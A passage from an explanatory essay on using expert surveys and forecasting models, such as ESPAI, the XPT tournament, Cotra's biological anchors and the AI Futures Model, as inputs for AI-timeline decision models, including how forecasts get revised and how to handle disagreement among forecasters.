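| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

At medium difficulty, moving the median from 2050 to 2040 adds two percentage points to the recommended spending rate, while moving it from 2040 to 2030 adds eighteen. A shift like the one between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2060 to 2047, would probably change the rate very little. Every rate in the table is above the 3% or less that Cook and Corlouer thought funders concerned with AI risk were spending. Their main advice, to spend faster, therefore doesn't depend on which date is right, although the amount does. They also ran a Monte Carlo simulation to find plans that work well across many scenarios, and the results favoured faster spending too.

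Expert answers can also enter a model as forecasts of the factors that determine the date. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, published in 2020 when she worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the best-known model that can be used this way. It starts with a distribution for the computation needed to train transformative AI, meaning software with at least as great an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra based this distribution on comparisons with the human brain and other biological quantities. The model then forecasts how much computation a developer could afford each year from hardware prices, the most anyone would spend on training, and improvements in algorithms. Its probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the distribution at or below the amount a developer could afford by then.

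The 2022 forecasting tournament asked its participants about all three trends. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put the superforecasters' median answers into the model and left Cotra's distribution of computing requirements unchanged.

| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Years for spending on the largest run to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
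| Years for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Years for algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Chance that the computation is affordable by 2050 | about 46% | about 20% |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2050 | about 2090 |

Spending made the most difference. If the rates in the table held from 2025 to 2050, the cost of the largest training run would grow about a thousandfold at Cotra's rate and eightfold at the superforecasters'. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but the tournament had asked only about image classification, where progress is probably easier than on AI in general. The chance by 2050 ranged from 7% to 32% when the inputs were set to the extremes of the 90% interval around the superforecasters' medians.

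In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, while the model with their inputs gave about 35%. The survey defined transformative AI by economic growth of more than 15% in a year, which accounts for some of the gap. The superforecasters had also forecast when an AI could pass four tests, including a two-hour Turing test with a hostile questioner. Their median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046, according to Hadshar. A modeller could honestly describe either 2060 or 2090 as a date based on these superforecasters.

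The superforecasters' inputs also quickly became outdated. By 2023, developers had already spent more on a single training run than the superforecasters had expected by the end of 2024. The answers could also be used in Epoch's Direct Approach model, which uses newer data and replaces the biological comparisons in Cotra's model with measured trends in how AI improves with scale. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives a median of 2036 with that model's default inputs.

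### Misreading the input

A modeller who takes a date from a single survey wave treats a changeable forecast as a fixed quantity. In the example, anyone who used the 2022 survey would have advised the government against preparing, then had to reverse that advice after the next survey, fourteen months later. Cotra's median also moved from 2050 to 2040 between 2020 and 2022. A model with a very detailed treatment of costs can still have an error of this size because of one input.

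The width of the averaged curve reflects both each researcher's uncertainty and the disagreement between researchers, but a model that draws dates from it treats all of that width as one person's uncertainty. In 2023, the respondent at the 15th percentile gave HLMI a 0% chance within ten years, and the one at the 85th gave 50%. If the government's deadline were ten years from the survey, its expected loss would be zero under the first forecast and $20 billion under the second. Researchers may not realise how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot", and 44% said "not much".

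Disagreement among experts doesn't affect the calculation of a single expected loss, which uses only the average of their forecasts. It matters a good deal to someone who can learn and change course, because if two camps disagree, at least one is wrong, and it may be possible to find out which before HLMI arrives. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimated the benefit of finding out, using the spending model. A funder who is nearly certain of medium-length timelines, and then learns that short ones are right, gains 40% in utility by changing the spending plan. A funder who makes the reverse discovery gains 20%. Small changes in the weight given to each view had little effect.

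Disagreement among respondents also affects how a period without HLMI should change the forecast. In the earlier imaginary survey of two people, with medians of 10 and 100 years, the average chance of arrival in the next year starts at 3.7%. After twenty years without HLMI, the respondent with the 10-year median looks much less credible, and the average, weighted by how well each forecast has fared, falls to 2.0%. The constant-rate shortcut in the example leaves out this fall.

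The band for sampling error causes the opposite mistake because it is far too narrow to describe the uncertainty about the date. Suppose individual probabilities for 2035 have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, which roughly fits the spread of the published answers. The 95% band around the average is then about ±1.4 points for the 1,714 people who answered in 2023 and ±2.7 for the 461 who answered in 2022. If the modeller varies the input only within the 2023 band, the expected loss stays between $11.2 billion and $12.3 billion, and preparing looks like a safe choice. Changing the answer format moves the expected loss from $8.7 billion to $15.5 billion. Running the model a million times instead of a thousand doesn't fix this, since it only makes the result more precise for the same inputs.

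A further problem for models that use several milestones is that the forecasts may all be wrong in the same direction. If ten milestones each have a 29% chance of arriving by 2035, and a model draws their dates independently, at least six arrive by then in about 4% of runs. If the milestones all depend on one underlying pace of progress and arrive together, that happens in 29% of runs. An economic model in which the damage comes from many changes at once would therefore miss most of the risk if it drew the dates independently.

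There is good reason to expect shared errors. Epoch AI found in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that forecasters who gave earlier dates for HLMI tended to give higher benchmark forecasts, and individual forecasters also repeat their mistakes. In January 2026 Cotra, by then at METR, guessed that the best model at the end of the year would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, up from five for its predecessor, though with a range from 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative.

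The correlation between milestones isn't perfect. Epoch AI notes that some people with late dates for HLMI expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but think the scores mean little. The 2016 respondents also gave dates that were too early for games and robots and too late for language. A reasonable fix is to draw one random speed of progress for each run, apply it to every milestone, and add a smaller random error to each milestone separately.

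### How far a sound forecast can move

A forecast that moved 13 years in fourteen months may still have been a good one. A forecaster who expects to be more confident next year should already be more confident today, so her current probability must equal the average of those she might hold next year. Her forecast can change a great deal, as long as she couldn't have predicted the direction.

This rule applies to the probability of arrival by a fixed year, not to the median date. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, the median date predictably moves one year later for each year that passes without HLMI. The small chance that HLMI arrives during the year offsets this shift.

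Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast probability of human-level AI by 2047 rose from roughly 35% to 50%. Suppose that in mid-2022 there was a one-in-four chance of a breakthrough as striking as ChatGPT, which would raise the probability to 50%, and a three-in-four chance of an ordinary year, which would lower it to 30%. The weighted average is 35%, so the 2022 forecast would have been sound, and the probability would have risen because the less likely outcome occurred.

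The starting probability of a sound forecast determines how much it should move, on average, before the outcome is known. HLMI will either arrive by 2047 or not, so a forecast of 35% must end at 0% or 100%. The variance of that final outcome is 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23. Since revisions to a sound forecast can't be predicted from earlier ones, their squares must add up to 0.23 on average. The 15-point rise in 2023 accounts for 0.15², or 0.0225, which is a tenth of the total. The forecast therefore has room for about ten revisions of that size before it is settled, or one every two and a half years. One in fourteen months is a little fast, but a single revision can't show that the forecasters were badly calibrated.

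A long run of revisions in the same direction would be better evidence that forecasters are reasoning poorly, but the three ESPAI surveys give only two revisions. After allowing for the passage of time, researchers' dates for HLMI moved earlier from 2016 to 2022 and again in 2023, and two revisions would go the same way half the time by chance. An average over many people can also keep moving in one direction when each of them is reasoning well, because some people learn of news later than others.

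### Repairing the models

One remedy is to randomize the question as well as the date. In each run, the computer picks one of the two answer formats at random, then draws a date from the distribution for the group that answered in that format. For the 2023 HLMI answers, this gives a 30% chance by 2035. If half the runs use the FAOL question instead, the chance falls to 19%. The result is a weighted average, so the weights determine whether the government prepares, and nobody knows the right weights. The method is worth using if the modeller records which input each run used and reports the groups separately.

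I would not choose the survey year at random, as I would the question format. The two formats are competing measurements of the same opinion, but people surveyed in 2023 could know everything that was known in 2022 plus another fourteen months of events. Weighting both years equally puts the chance of human-level AI by 2035 at 25%, partly because half the weight goes to forecasts made before ChatGPT was released.

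The older waves are more useful for estimating how much forecasts get revised. From 2022 to 2023 the horizon fell from 38 years to 24. Another revision in the same proportion would shorten it to about 15 years and put the chance of HLMI by 2035 at 42%. A revision in the opposite direction would return it to 38 years and put the chance at 20%. The average, 31%, is almost what the model gave without any revisions. But a later survey could easily put the chance on either side of the 25% threshold, which is a good reason for the government to prefer preparations that it can start small and enlarge. The size of the revision term is a guess, since it rests on two past revisions of very different sizes.

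Adjusting for milestones is harder than it looks. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, does it by measuring how fast events have moved compared with its own story. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put the pace of measurable progress at about 65% of the scenario's, and later data raised that to about 75%. The scenario appeared in April 2025 and had AI take over all of a leading company's coding at the start of 2027. At 75% of that speed the date becomes

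2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / 0.75 ≈ 2027.6

or the middle of 2027. At 60% it would be early 2028. Kokotajlo gave this little weight and moved his overall forecast by only one month because of it.

ESPAI has no detailed scenario to compare with events, but the 2023 milestones allow a rough comparison. Under the faster view described earlier, everything takes only a third of the time that respondents expected. Someone who began with even odds on that view would favour it by a little under two to one after taking into account the solved mathematics problem, the lack of a house-wiring robot and the absence of HLMI. The chance of HLMI by 2035 then rises from 23% to about 43%. For someone who initially gave the faster view only a 10% chance, it rises to 28%. Most of the increase therefore comes from the starting opinion, which no survey measured. The increase also depends on treating a surprise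 in mathematics as evidence about surgery and plumbing, which HLMI includes.

The easiest remedy is to publish the output for each input, as Cook and Corlouer did with their nine cases. For a yes-or-no decision, the modeller can also give the median date at which the answer changes. In the government's case, viewed from 2023, preparing is worthwhile if the median date is before about 2052. The answer is therefore yes for a reader who trusts the HLMI question and no for one who trusts the respondents who typed probabilities. Adamczewski's advice to quote two points on the curve, the 20% and 80% years, helps for the same reason.

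### Forecasts that come from models

The AI Futures Project doesn't use the surveys to set its dates. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that experts are far from a consensus, that most seem not to have thought much about forecasting AGI, and that the date from the 2023 survey depends heavily on the definition used. The project instead extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizons, allowing for changes in computing power and for AI speeding up AI research. It runs many simulations with different settings, then adjusts the results by judgement.

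Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland published the history of their own forecasts in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). They give median dates for AGI, which they now define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's first two dates are rough because Lifland inferred them from the probabilities Kokotajlo had given for 2040.

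| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

These are the same two people throughout, so the changes can't come from a new sample, which *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) gives as a reason for tracking individuals. Their revisions are at least as large as ESPAI's. Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, by 29 years in total. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, five in a row towards earlier dates would happen about once in 32 tries. That is mild evidence that he was slow to respond to the news, and he has written that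 he used to discount early dates because he thought the people drawn to AI were biased towards them. He attributes one of the five revisions, a move to 2035 in mid-2024, partly to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. Then, in 2025, both men moved to later dates.

When the group rebuilt its model in December 2025, the date for full automation of coding moved three to five years later. The group said that better modelling had changed its views more than anything that had happened in the world. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They now thought that the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every four months, instead of the five and a half they had previously assumed. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo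 also reduced the length of task he thought AI would need to manage, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one.

By August the group had two more ways to estimate the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar answers, so the group became somewhat more confident. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the median dates for automated coding were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. They gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2030, 2050 and 2070, respectively.

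Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with most of the acceleration due to AI. The AI Futures Project calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of that by November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all its authors now expect AI able to replace every human researcher at an AI company to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down.

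The revised model kept the original settings but discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate, which is the same operation as discarding draws that fall before today. Among the remaining futures, the median date for the AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026 moved the date later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the growth in most of those futures. Simple extrapolations of other trends gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

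Outcomes given a 4% probability should happen about one time in 25 even when a model is well calibrated, so this one doesn't prove that the model was miscalibrated. The authors still treat it as a failure and have looked for the cause, but have not yet reached a firm conclusion. Anyone can see which observation changed the model's forecast and by how much, whereas nobody knows why the ESPAI respondents' forecasts changed in 2023.

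The surveys are still worth keeping as inputs. The AI Futures Model also depends on judgement, since its developers say that only some of its settings rest on data and the others are intuitive guesses. In August, three people working with the same model had 90% dates that ranged over forty years. ESPAI averages the guesses of 1,714 people who don't share a model, and Grace and colleagues note that an average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when the individual guesses are not. They want the survey used alongside hardware trends, economic analysis and the views of skilled forecasters.

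The two kinds of forecast also cover different events. The AI Futures Project's milestones are about coding, AI research and other thinking work, and the project calls its step from research ability to general ability very rough. HLMI includes physical tasks such as wiring houses and doing surgery, more cheaply than people do. The AI Futures Project's dates are the better input for a model of what happens to software companies. A model of the whole labour market needs a forecast that includes physical work, and ESPAI provides one of the few such forecasts based on a question asked more than once.
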